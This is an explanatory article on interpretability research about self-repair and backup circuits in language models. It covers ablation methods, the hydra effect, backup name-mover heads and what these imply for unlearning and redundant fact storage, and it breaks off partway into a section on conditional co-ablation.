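# Self-repair and backup circuits as evidence of redundant fact storage in language models

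## How a language model recalls a fact, and what ablation measures

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and many of its predictions depend on facts it learned in training. To find out which part of the network holds a given fact, researchers often disable one part during a run and see how the answer changes. Sometimes they disable a part that clearly pushes the model toward the right word, and the model still gives the right word. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled single layers of a 7-billion-parameter model and found that later layers often compensated for much of the lost contribution, which researchers call self-repair.

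A model that still recalls a fact after losing a part may have stored the fact twice, but there can also be other reasons. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the model produces its answer. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to delete a fact from a model, because a deletion that misses one of two copies has failed.

### From the prompt to the answer

Take the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", an example from Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. A model that has the fact continues with "German". It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models in that paper). A layer does not overwrite the vector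 at a token. It adds to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to. The stream itself does no processing. Whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

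Attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers write to the stream. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each copying information from earlier tokens into the current token's stream. Only heads can move information between tokens. An MLP layer works on one token at a time. It passes that token's vector through thousands of simple units, called neurons, and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit of "German" compared with the others, the more likely the model is to write it next.

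Since the final vector is a sum, the logit of "German" is also a sum, with a contribution from each head and each MLP layer. The model rescales the final vector before it computes the logits, so this sum is exact only if we hold that scale fixed.

The standard account of how a fact gets into this sum comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. The account has two main stages. Fact lookup happens at the last token of the subject, here "Merkel", where early MLP layers load attributes of the person from the weights. To show this, Geva and colleagues translated the vector at that token into vocabulary words and counted how many of the top 50 were related to the subject. The share was close to half in the later layers. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early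 MLP layers at that token in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

Extraction happens at the last token of the prompt, here "is". The words "mother tongue" specify the attribute, and heads in the upper layers attend from "is" to "Merkel" and write that attribute into the residual stream. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, the top word in the output of at least one attention layer was the word the model then gave. The same was true of MLP layers in 31.3%. The heads do select the attribute, since before extraction the right one was on average only about 1,000th in the subject vector's ranking of words.

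### Ablation

Ablation means replacing a component's output during a run to see what changes without it. The weights stay the same, so the next run is normal. The result depends heavily on what replaces the output.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. This is simple, but zero isn't inherently a neutral value, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that zero ablation can push a model far outside its usual range of activity, so that some of the damage comes from later layers receiving unusual input. Mean ablation replaces the output with the component's average output over many texts. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), that average covers 20,000 samples, with a separate value for each token position. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different text, for example "The mother tongue of Bill Gates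 is". A single replacement text gives a noisy result, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 for each ablation.

These methods remove different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the text. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Resample ablation also keeps some of the output, namely whatever is common to the two texts. For example, the answer to both the Merkel and Gates prompts is a language, so a head that raises the logit of every language name would still do so after the swap.

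Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found such heads in Pythia-2.8B. These heads attend to the relation words and raise the scores of many answers of the right type, including the correct one, whatever the subject. When the researchers replaced the output of the strongest of these heads with output from other prompts, performance did not fall on average. It held up because the swap left the heads' contribution in place, not because the model repaired itself.

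A large drop in performance can also be ambiguous. If the model no longer answers "German" after a component is removed, that component may hold the fact, or the model may need it for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the heads and MLP layers that matter most for each of six tasks in five models. Removing the set for one task reduced accuracy on an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own set did.

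### Direct and total effect

There are two ways to put a number on what a component does for an answer, and self-repair is the gap between them. Let Y be the logit of "German", Z the component under study, z its normal output and z′ the replacement. Let M stand for all the other components and m for their normal outputs. In the definitions that McGrath and colleagues give:

total effect = Y(Z = z′) − Y(Z = z)

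direct effect = Y(Z = z′, M = m) − Y(Z = z)

When researchers measure the total effect, later components run on the altered stream and may react to it. To measure the direct effect, they hold those components at their normal outputs, so only Z's own contribution to the sum changes. Because the logit is a sum, they can get the direct effect without a second run by multiplying Z's output by the vocabulary matrix and reading off the entry for "German". This method is called direct logit attribution. Both formulas give a negative number when the component helps the answer, but researchers often report the contribution itself, as a positive number.

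Here is an invented case. Head A adds 3 to the logit of "German", and a later head B adds 0.5.

| | Head A | Head B | Everything else | Logit of "German" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 12 |
| A at zero, the rest frozen | 0 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 9 |
| A at zero, the rest free to react | 0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 11 |

The direct effect of the ablation is 9 − 12 = −3, and the total effect is 11 − 12 = −1. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated component's own direct effect. Here that is −1 − (−3) = 2, so later parts of the model made up two of the three lost points.

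Ablating a component can have a total effect near zero even when no other component takes over its work. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model whose output is the sum of what two components write. The early component writes some value, say 3. If the later one always writes the negative of that value, the sum is 0 in the intact model and still 0 after the early component is ablated, because both then write nothing. If the later component instead writes 3 when the early one is ablated and nothing otherwise, the sum is 3 in both runs. The total effect is zero in both cases, but the later component takes over the lost work only in the second.

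The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. An MLP layer at the "Merkel" token has no direct effect on the answer, because whatever it writes there can reach the logits only after some head has carried it to "is", but its total effect may be very large. A measure of self-repair that starts from the direct effect therefore measures what happens at the last token, where extraction takes place. Hochman and colleagues similarly observe that research on the hydra effect has mostly concerned the flow of information to the final token, and much less the layers that do the lookup. So a high self-repair figure is evidence about how the model reads a fact out, and it would take a separate argument to infer how many times the model stores the fact.

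### Suppressing an answer and removing a fact

An ablation lasts for one run, whereas an unlearning edit permanently changes the weights. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model should lose the knowledge in a forget set and keep the knowledge in a retain set. Some methods lower the probability of texts about the target. Others train the model to refuse questions about it or give a substitute answer.

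Any of these can suppress a fact, stopping a model from writing "German" while the weights that supplied the word remain. The fact is removed only if the weights no longer carry it, which a missing answer does not establish. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts suppression at the bottom of a three-step scale and, at the top, a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for results close to that top step. This standard is clear for a list of documents but awkward for a single fact, which may follow from any number of texts. Yoon and colleagues also raise the problem of entailment, asking whether a model that forgets that Paris is the capital of France should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the capital.

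Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a criterion that fits single facts better. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949, and that a developer had trained and then edited the model in the same way. If the edit truly removes the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two histories. In symbols,

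I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is now the correct answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning edit, and I the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The criterion makes sense only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

This kind of mutual information can't feasibly be computed for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They unlearned a set of largely unrelated facts, retrained the model on most of them, and tested it on the rest. For facts from the model's original training, retraining recovered at least 88% of the earlier accuracy with every unlearning method they tried. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing accounts for some of that 88%. Even so, the retraining could hardly have taught the model the facts it was tested on, so most of them must still have been in the weights.

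A model can sometimes recover an unlearned answer without retraining. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a test with questions such as the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date. When the researchers supplied the stock wording that leads up to the name, the unlearned model completed it correctly about 90% of the time. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the wording around the name rather than the name itself. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists several other studies in which unlearning behaved like reversible suppression.

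A fact that comes back in this way was still somewhere in the weights, but the edit may never have touched the place where it was stored, so its return does not show that the model had stored it twice. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, suspect that edits targeting whichever components most affect the output tend to change extraction and leave the fact in the residual stream, where it can still be extracted another way. They therefore edit the MLP layers that do the lookup.

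### Copies, paths and backups

A copy of a fact is a set of weights that can supply the fact when every other set that supplies it is disabled. A copy may span several layers. If "German" becomes available at "Merkel" only when three MLP layers all contribute, those three layers together hold one copy.

A path is a sequence of components through which a fact reaches the output, and several paths may draw on one copy of the fact. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" in four open models. They found that the year affects the answer by two routes, one through the subject's tokens and one straight to the last token, and that most queries use both. They use "route" to mean a way for information to travel, "not a separate set of components".

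A backup is a component that matters little in the intact model but more once another component is removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes backup heads that begin to contribute to the answer only after three other heads are ablated. The task is to repeat the right name from earlier in the prompt, so these backups are not supplying a second copy of a stored fact.

Two hypothetical models both answer "German". One has a single store, and three heads at the last token read from it. The other has two stores, each with its own reader. In both models, any single reader is enough to produce the answer.

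| What the researcher disables | One store, three readers | Two stores, one reader each |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | Answer survives | Answer survives |
| One store | Answer lost | Answer survives |
| All readers | Answer lost, store intact | Answer lost, both stores intact |

An experiment can distinguish the two designs only by disabling a store. Disabling one reader at a time gives the same result in both, whichever reader is chosen. The bottom row shows suppression, in which the model no longer answers but a new reader could still recover the fact. To remove the fact, an unlearning edit has to change one store in the first design and two in the second.

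Something like the three-reader model is common in practice. Chughtai and colleagues found that several heads in Pythia-2.8B read from the same enriched subject and that their contributions add up. Some of these heads bring out the same attribute whatever the question, so they raise the score of "basketball" even when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan comes from. When several heads favor the right word, it can have enough margin to remain the top prediction after one of them is removed, even if no other component changes what it does. In that case there is no self-repair, let alone a second copy of the fact.

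In real models, though, stores and readers are not always separate. Geva and colleagues found that in 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, some attention head had the link from subject to attribute in its own weights. Such a head might count as a copy of the fact if it could still supply "German" with the early MLP layers disabled. Geva and colleagues ran a similar test by giving the upper attention layers subject vectors from early in the network, before lookup had finished. Extraction became up to 50% less frequent, so much of it survived. The surviving answers may have come from the heads' own weights, or the early vectors may already have contained enough of the fact for the heads to read.

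## Removing whole layers during factual recall: the hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind discovered self-repair while trying to automate ablation studies. A program would remove a language model's components one after another to map which ones a prediction depends on. This works only if removing an important component does visible damage. In their model the damage was often much smaller than they expected, and their July 2023 paper is largely an attempt to explain why.

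### The model, the prompts and the ablations

The 7-billion-parameter model follows the design of Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind language model. It has 32 layers, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. DeepMind trained it without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Researchers who had found backup heads in the much smaller GPT-2 Small suspected that dropout had caused them. Since the DeepMind model also shows self-repair, dropout can't be necessary for it.

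The prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced to test whether an edit changes a fact or only the model's choice of words. Each record has a subject, a relation, a true answer and a false one, along with paraphrases and other test prompts. McGrath and colleagues used only the subject and relation, which gave them 1,209 unfinished sentences such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the right answer is "baseball". The source is slightly uncertain, because *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives 1,209 as the exact size of Known-Facts, a separate collection from the same 2022 work.

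The team ablated each of the 64 attention and MLP layers in turn on every prompt, for a total of 77,376 combinations of prompt and layer. They used resample ablation at the last token, replacing the layer's output with its output on each of 15 other texts from the same set of prompts, and averaged the effects. Each replacement was therefore an output that the layer really produces, whereas the average used in mean ablation may be a vector that no real text would produce.

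On average, the swap reduced the ablated layer's own contribution to the answer to about zero, so the replacement texts, although similar in form, did little to favor the right word.

### Direct effects that exceed total effects

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top word. They first subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary, so that a shift shared by all words would not count.

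For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the answer's logit (the total effect) by less than the layer's own contribution to it (the direct effect). Except in the late layers, the two measures hardly correlated. The researchers had expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers that use its output.

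This is a problem for anyone who uses ablation to decide where to edit a model. If a layer contributes a lot but the model largely compensates for its loss, that layer will rank low when layers are ordered by total effect. McGrath and colleagues also suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighboring ones in other models, which still kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy without retraining. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether a deleted layer did little or later layers made up for its loss, so one also has to examine what the later layers do.

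### Measuring every layer again after the ablation

When ablating a layer lowers the logit by less than that layer contributed, the contributions of later layers (or the final rescaling of the vector) must have changed to make up the difference. McGrath and colleagues therefore recorded the contribution of every attention and MLP layer in an intact run, ablated one layer, and recorded all the contributions again. The ablation can't affect earlier layers, and any change in the contributions of later layers is part of the model's response to it.

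"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives an example in which attention layer 18, which normally contributes a good deal to the answer, was ablated. Attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more than it had in the intact model. The effect is named after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, though the comparison is loose, as a footnote in the paper explains, because the model's compensation is only partial.

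In the same runs, the later MLP layers kept roughly the same pattern of contributions, but many of these contributions became smaller. Several had been negative in the intact model, lowering the logit of the word that the attention layers were raising, and they lowered it less after attention layer 18 was removed. The remaining attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues conclude from this that the layers are only loosely coupled, meaning that removing one affects just a few of those after it.

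That conclusion rests on each layer's contribution to a single word's logit, which could stay the same even if the layer's output changed a lot. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much this changed the whole vector that each later layer adds to the residual stream. Later layers changed a lot when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model but little when it was in the second half, even though the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the word being predicted. So loose coupling seems to hold for the second half of the model, at least on the ten grade-school math problems used for this result.

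This is compatible with self-repair. A layer's output in a model of that size is a vector of thousands of numbers, and only its component along one direction contributes to the logit of "baseball". A response that is small compared with the whole vector can still be large along that direction.

### A toy model of substitution and erasure

Attention layer 20 and the late MLP layers both pushed the logit back up, but in different ways. The toy model from the previous section covers both cases. McGrath and colleagues write it with x for the early component and f for the later one:

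y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the input, y is the output, and in the intact model x simply equals u. Ablation sets x to 0. The two versions of f are:

erasure: f = −x

self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

The paper's label for the second function is narrower than the usual sense of self-repair, so "substitution" is a clearer name for it.

Real models make up only part of a loss, so the table below includes a partial version of each. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* gives a case in which the later component cancels 70% of the early one. The last row is an invented counterpart in which a substitute supplies 70% of what was lost. In all four rows, u is 10.

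| Later component | Intact model (x + f = y) | x ablated (x + f = y) | Change in f | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erases everything | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | +10 | 0 |
| Substitutes fully | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 | +10 | 0 |
| Erases 70% | 10 − 7 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | +7 | −3 |
| Substitutes 70% | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 7 = 7 | +7 | −3 |

The last two rows have the same direct effect (−10), compensation (+7) and total effect (−3), so a researcher who had only these three numbers would report 70% self-repair in both. But with erasure the output falls from 3 to 0, which eliminates x's entire net effect in the intact model, while with substitution 7 of the original 10 remain.

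Erasing components and substitutes differ in their value of f before the ablation. An erasing component's f starts below zero and returns to zero, while a substitute's starts near zero and rises. Attention layer 20 looks more like a substitute, and the late MLP layers look like erasing components.

### How much of the loss comes back

To go from single examples to all the prompts, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in every later layer. For an ablation of attention layer m they define the compensatory effect as

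CE = Σ ΔDE(attention layers m+1 to 32) + Σ ΔDE(MLP layers m to 32)

where ΔDE is a layer's direct contribution to the answer after the ablation minus its contribution in the intact model. The second sum starts at m because the MLP layer with the same number comes after the attention layer. When the ablated layer is itself an MLP layer, both sums start at m+1. Apart from the final rescaling, this is the same quantity as the self-repair defined earlier.

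As an invented example, suppose attention layer 18 adds 5 to the logit of "baseball". Removing it raises attention layer 20's contribution from 1 to 2.5 and the later MLP layers' combined contribution from −4 to −2. The compensatory effect is 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, or 70% of the loss, so the logit falls by 1.5. More than half of the compensation comes from the MLP layers lowering the logit less than before.

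For each layer, McGrath and colleagues then plotted the compensatory effect against the direct effect, with one point per prompt, and fitted a straight line. The slope gives the share of the loss that the model recovers. The variance explained measures how closely the individual prompts follow the line.

The two effects correlate well only between the middle and late layers. Early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect, so there is little direct contribution to make up for. The last few layers have almost nothing after them that could respond. In the middle layers, where the response is strongest, downstream changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The slope was below one for every attention layer past layer 13, so on average the model recovered only part of the loss.

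The line fit best at attention layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. The later layers therefore responded very regularly from prompt to prompt, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the answer survived. If they had restored exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt, the line would have explained 100% of the variance.

At that same layer, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that erased less. When the team ablated earlier layers, changes in attention accounted for much more of the compensation, but by layer 22 the MLP response had become considerably more predictive, and by layer 23 it made up nearly all of the compensation. The paper attributes the 92% to the hydra effect, by which it means the whole response. If the term covers only a later attention layer contributing more, it describes very little of the most regular compensation in the experiment.

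An MLP layer can lower the score of "baseball" in proportion to how strongly the attention layers have raised it without storing anything about Honus Wagner. It only needs to read from the residual stream which word has the highest score. This fixed erasure would also explain the tight fit, because a layer that always cancels the same share of its input produces compensation in exact proportion to the loss. A second store of the fact could also produce a straight line, but only if its strength scaled with that of the first across prompts.

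The middle layers are a better place to look for duplication, because attention layers there do contribute more after an ablation. But the experiment ablated layers only at the last token of the prompt. If this model recalls facts the way Geva and colleagues described for GPT-2, the early MLP layers at "Wagner" kept loading the player's attributes in every run, and attention layer 20 could have read "baseball" from the same place as attention layer 18. The experiment disabled layers that read the fact, one at a time, but never the layers that store it, so a model with one copy of the fact could have produced all of these results.

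### Erasure in models that nobody has ablated

If the late MLP layers were erasing the answer before the ablation, such opposition should also be visible in ordinary runs. Later work has found a lot of it, though not always in the same layers or form.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, traced one case from start to finish in a four-layer model. A head in the first layer writes a vector to the residual stream, which stays almost unchanged through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight heads write in the opposite direction and together remove about 90% of it. To check that these six heads were responding to the first-layer head, the researchers subtracted that head's output from the information the six heads copy. About 91% of the vector then remained after the third attention layer, compared with 12% in a normal run.

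The same case shows how erasure can inflate a direct effect. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", direct logit attribution credits the early head with favoring "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues fed the head 300 unrelated texts instead, and the credit stayed the same, so it can't reflect anything the head computed from the prompt. Later heads were removing most of the head's output. In such cases, the measured "loss" from ablation is too large, and so is the repair calculated from it. This may explain some of the 70% in the DeepMind model.

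In larger models, the outputs of neighboring layers can partly oppose each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven open model families, a layer's output pointed partly against that of the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated). GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models were the exceptions. Most of the opposition came from MLP layers, as in McGrath and colleagues' experiment. The pattern was absent early in training and grew as training went on, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

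Patrawala and colleagues also scaled the first layer's output up and down, and the next layer's opposition grew and shrank almost linearly with it. When they removed the output altogether, the next layer sometimes began to write in the missing output's direction, mostly early in the network. That looks more like substitution than erasure, and they connect it to the self-repair in the DeepMind model. They also warn that complete removal puts a model into states that never occur in normal use, and that this boost may be unrelated to the correction they studied.

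These corrections are strongest in the first two-thirds of a model, while McGrath and colleagues found erasure in late MLP layers. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in Llama 3.1 70B mostly opposed the existing residual stream in the first half of the model and reinforced it in the second. These findings are compatible, because a late layer can reinforce most of the stream and still lower the score of the leading word. Still, the difference in depth means that correction between neighboring layers is only indirect support for erasure at layer 23.

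In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured contributions to the logit of the predicted word, down to single neurons, in 18 models. The contributions against the word added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favor. Oskin attributes most of this opposition to the model carrying the residual stream from layer to layer and keeping it organized, rather than to a rival circuit promoting another answer. These totals don't show which opposing contributions would weaken after a particular ablation, but they do show that models have a large amount of opposition that could weaken.

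An ordinary ablation has only two settings, on and off. It therefore can't reveal whether a later component switches on when something goes missing, as the substitute in the toy model does, or follows the earlier component in proportion all the time. Ahmad and colleagues turned the signal down gradually instead. Their four models had to judge whether factual statements were true, and in each model one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. As the researchers weakened these neurons, they tracked 81 later components, mostly small units such as single neurons. For 68 of them the contribution followed a reliable slope:

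contribution = fixed part + gain × strength of the signal

In 52 of the 68 units the gain was negative, so they opposed the signal, and opposed it less as it weakened. The gain was already present in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is a weakening of this existing opposition, and they also use it to explain earlier findings, including those of McGrath and colleagues. That seems plausible for the late MLP layers but is less certain for attention layer 20, since Ahmad and colleagues studied different models on a single true-or-false task and chose the later components because their weights favor or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

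### What single-layer ablations leave open

The figure of 70% describes one model, one kind of prompt and the logit of one word. It doesn't measure how often the model would still have answered correctly. An ablation that lowers the logit of "baseball" by 1 may change the answer if the logit of "football" stays the same, but if "football" falls by 2, "baseball" increases its lead. McGrath and colleagues also used a single wording for each fact, so their results don't show whether the same layers would respond to a paraphrase.

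The figure isn't a reliable rule of thumb for other settings either. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* repeated the measurement for single heads on ordinary text and found that repair varied too much from one token to the next for a fixed rate, such as 70% for every late head, to hold. Sometimes the later response was larger than the loss, so the right word scored higher without the head than with it.

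Besides raising the score of "baseball", attention layer 18 may write other information about Wagner that later layers could use. McGrath and colleagues, who ablated only one layer at a time, found that those later layers hardly changed when layer 18 was removed. They may never have used the information, or attention layer 20 may have supplied it again. The second possibility would be much better evidence of duplication than a recovered logit, because a component that replaces everything another one wrote must have access to the same knowledge. McGrath and colleagues say that telling the two apart would take more detailed studies with several ablations. For instance, one could remove attention layers 18 and 20 together. If the later layers changed only then, layer 20 had been replacing more than layer 18's effect on the final score.

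Measuring whole layers also makes it impossible to tell substitution from erasure, because an attention layer's contribution is the sum of its heads' contributions. Suppose that attention layer 20's contribution to "baseball" rises from 1 to 2.5. One of its heads may have started to promote "baseball", which would be substitution. Or a head that used to push "baseball" down by 1.5 may have stopped doing so, in which case even the hydra effect would be erasure. McGrath and colleagues did not look at individual heads, and they list as open questions what the responding heads react to in the residual stream and whether the same heads respond from one prompt to the next.

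## Backup attention heads and how they are found

Eight months before the hydra-effect paper, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had already reported compensation by individual attention heads, which measurements of whole layers can't tell apart. The team was looking for the circuit, or subset of components, that GPT-2 Small uses to perform one simple language task. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They discovered the backup heads when they removed the heads that seemed to matter most.

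### The indirect-object task

The task is to finish a sentence with its indirect object, the person who receives something. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". One way to find it is to list the names in the sentence, cross out any that occur twice, and give the one that is left. Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name ("Mary") minus the logit of the repeated name ("John"). The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

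The circuit they found has 26 heads and works roughly in that order. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, the S-inhibition heads, bring this information to the last token and steer later heads away from "John". Three name-mover heads in the late layers then attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, they passed the vectors of many names through each head's weights. The input name was among the top five output words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two further heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of whichever name they attend to, a behavior that *Copy Suppression* later studied in detail.

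### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about who gave what to whom. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

After the name mover heads were ablated, several remaining heads whose direct effects had been small became the main contributors to the right name. The two negative name movers also suppressed the right name less than before, and one now promoted it. The ablation therefore showed both mechanisms from McGrath and colleagues' toy model, substitution and weaker erasure.

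The team labeled eight heads "backup name movers" because they belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2% after the ablation, a cutoff the paper calls arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its score.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later measured how the contributions shift. They used zero ablation and a single sentence template, so their figures differ somewhat from the originals. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29.

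| Direct contribution to the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

The remaining heads made up 2.28 of the 2.52 points, and slightly more than half of that came from the 133 heads outside the list of eight. Those 133 include the negative name movers, so some of this recovery comes from those heads erasing less.

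### Spare readers of a name in the prompt

These backup heads read the answer from the prompt, so they are not a second copy of a stored fact. They match the earlier design with one store and several readers, with the prompt as the store. Replacing "Mary" in the prompt with another name would remove the answer for the name movers and all their backups at once.

The spare capacity is also uneven across the circuit. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers, which write the answer, the logit difference fell by 0.28. It fell by 1.31 when they ablated the S-inhibition heads, and by 1.34 when they ablated the induction heads, which help detect the repeated name. The name movers therefore have much better backup than the earlier heads that determine which name they copy. A researcher who saw only the name-mover result could easily overestimate how redundant the whole process is.

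### Why single ablations miss backups

Take two components, A and B, that each output 1, and suppose the model gives the right answer if at least one of them does. Computer scientists call this an OR gate. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) writes it in a form that a neural network can compute:

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B)

ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone.

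| | A | B | 1 − A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| A ablated | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B ablated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each single ablation has zero effect, so testing components one at a time would suggest that neither matters, although the output depends entirely on the pair. Many faster methods replace ablation with gradients, which estimate how the output responds to a tiny change in a component. These methods also fail here, because the ReLU receives −1 in the intact state and a tiny change in A or B leaves it negative, so the output doesn't change. When the researchers built this gate into a one-layer model with two heads, none of the three automated methods they tested identified both inputs.

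*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that backup heads tend to compensate only partly, so ablating an important head usually still has some effect, though a smaller one than its role would suggest. Gong and colleagues' measurements of the indirect-object circuit fit this description. Ablating the three name movers and eight backups one at a time lowered the logit difference by a combined 0.67 points, while ablating them all together lowered it by 1.30. Even then, about half of the original logit difference remained, and the correct name still had a higher logit than the wrong one on 71% of prompts. The model evidently has other backups besides these eight heads.

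One remedy is to start with all the components disabled and restore them one by one. In the OR gate, restoring either A or B brings the output back to 1, so this method detects both. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) did something similar in a small two-layer model. Ablating any one head in the second layer reduced accuracy by at most 1%. But the strongest head reached about 98% accuracy with every other second-layer head disabled, and so did the weaker heads together when only the strongest was disabled. As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains, restoring components works badly when they form a chain in which every link is necessary. Restoring one link of a broken chain does nothing, and only the last component stands out, so ordinary ablation works better for chains.

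### Testing whether a circuit is complete

Backups also cause trouble for anyone who wants to check a finished description of a circuit. The usual check is faithfulness, which compares the circuit running alone with the whole model. In the OR gate, a circuit that contains only A passes perfectly, since A alone produces an output of 1. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to keep matching when both lose the same parts:

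incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average logit difference, C the circuit, M the whole model and K any set of components inside the circuit. If C contains only A and K is also A, removing K makes the circuit output 0, while the model still outputs 1. The incompleteness is 1, which shows that C is missing B.

In GPT-2 Small, the two criteria ranked the circuits differently. A simpler circuit without the backups and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. The simpler circuit was more faithful, but it was much easier to show that it was incomplete. The full circuit also failed the hardest version of the completeness test. There are too many possible sets K to try them all, so the researchers searched for sets with large mismatches by adding heads one at a time, and found some where the mismatch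 reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues start from a narrower problem. Given a set of components that a researcher already knows about, which others begin to matter once that set is gone? Their method, conditional co-ablation, has five steps:

1. Choose the primary set. In GPT-2 Small this is the three name movers.
2. With the primary set in place, ablate each of the other 141 heads in turn and record how the logits change.
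3. Ablate the whole primary set at once and record the new logits as a baseline.
4. Keep the primary set ablated, ablate each of the other heads in turn again, and record the change from the new baseline.
5. For each head, subtract the size of the effect in step 2 from the size of the effect in step 4, and rank the heads by the difference.

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by the probability that the intact model gave it. A shift shared by all words therefore doesn't change the measured size, and changes to likely words affect it most. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the method can run on unlabeled prompts.

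A small invented model shows what the subtraction is for. Let P be the primary component, B a dormant backup, N a bystander, and C a component that the answer always needs. All of them normally output 1, and

output = C × [P + (1 − P) × B]

| Component ablated | Effect with P present | Effect with P ablated | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
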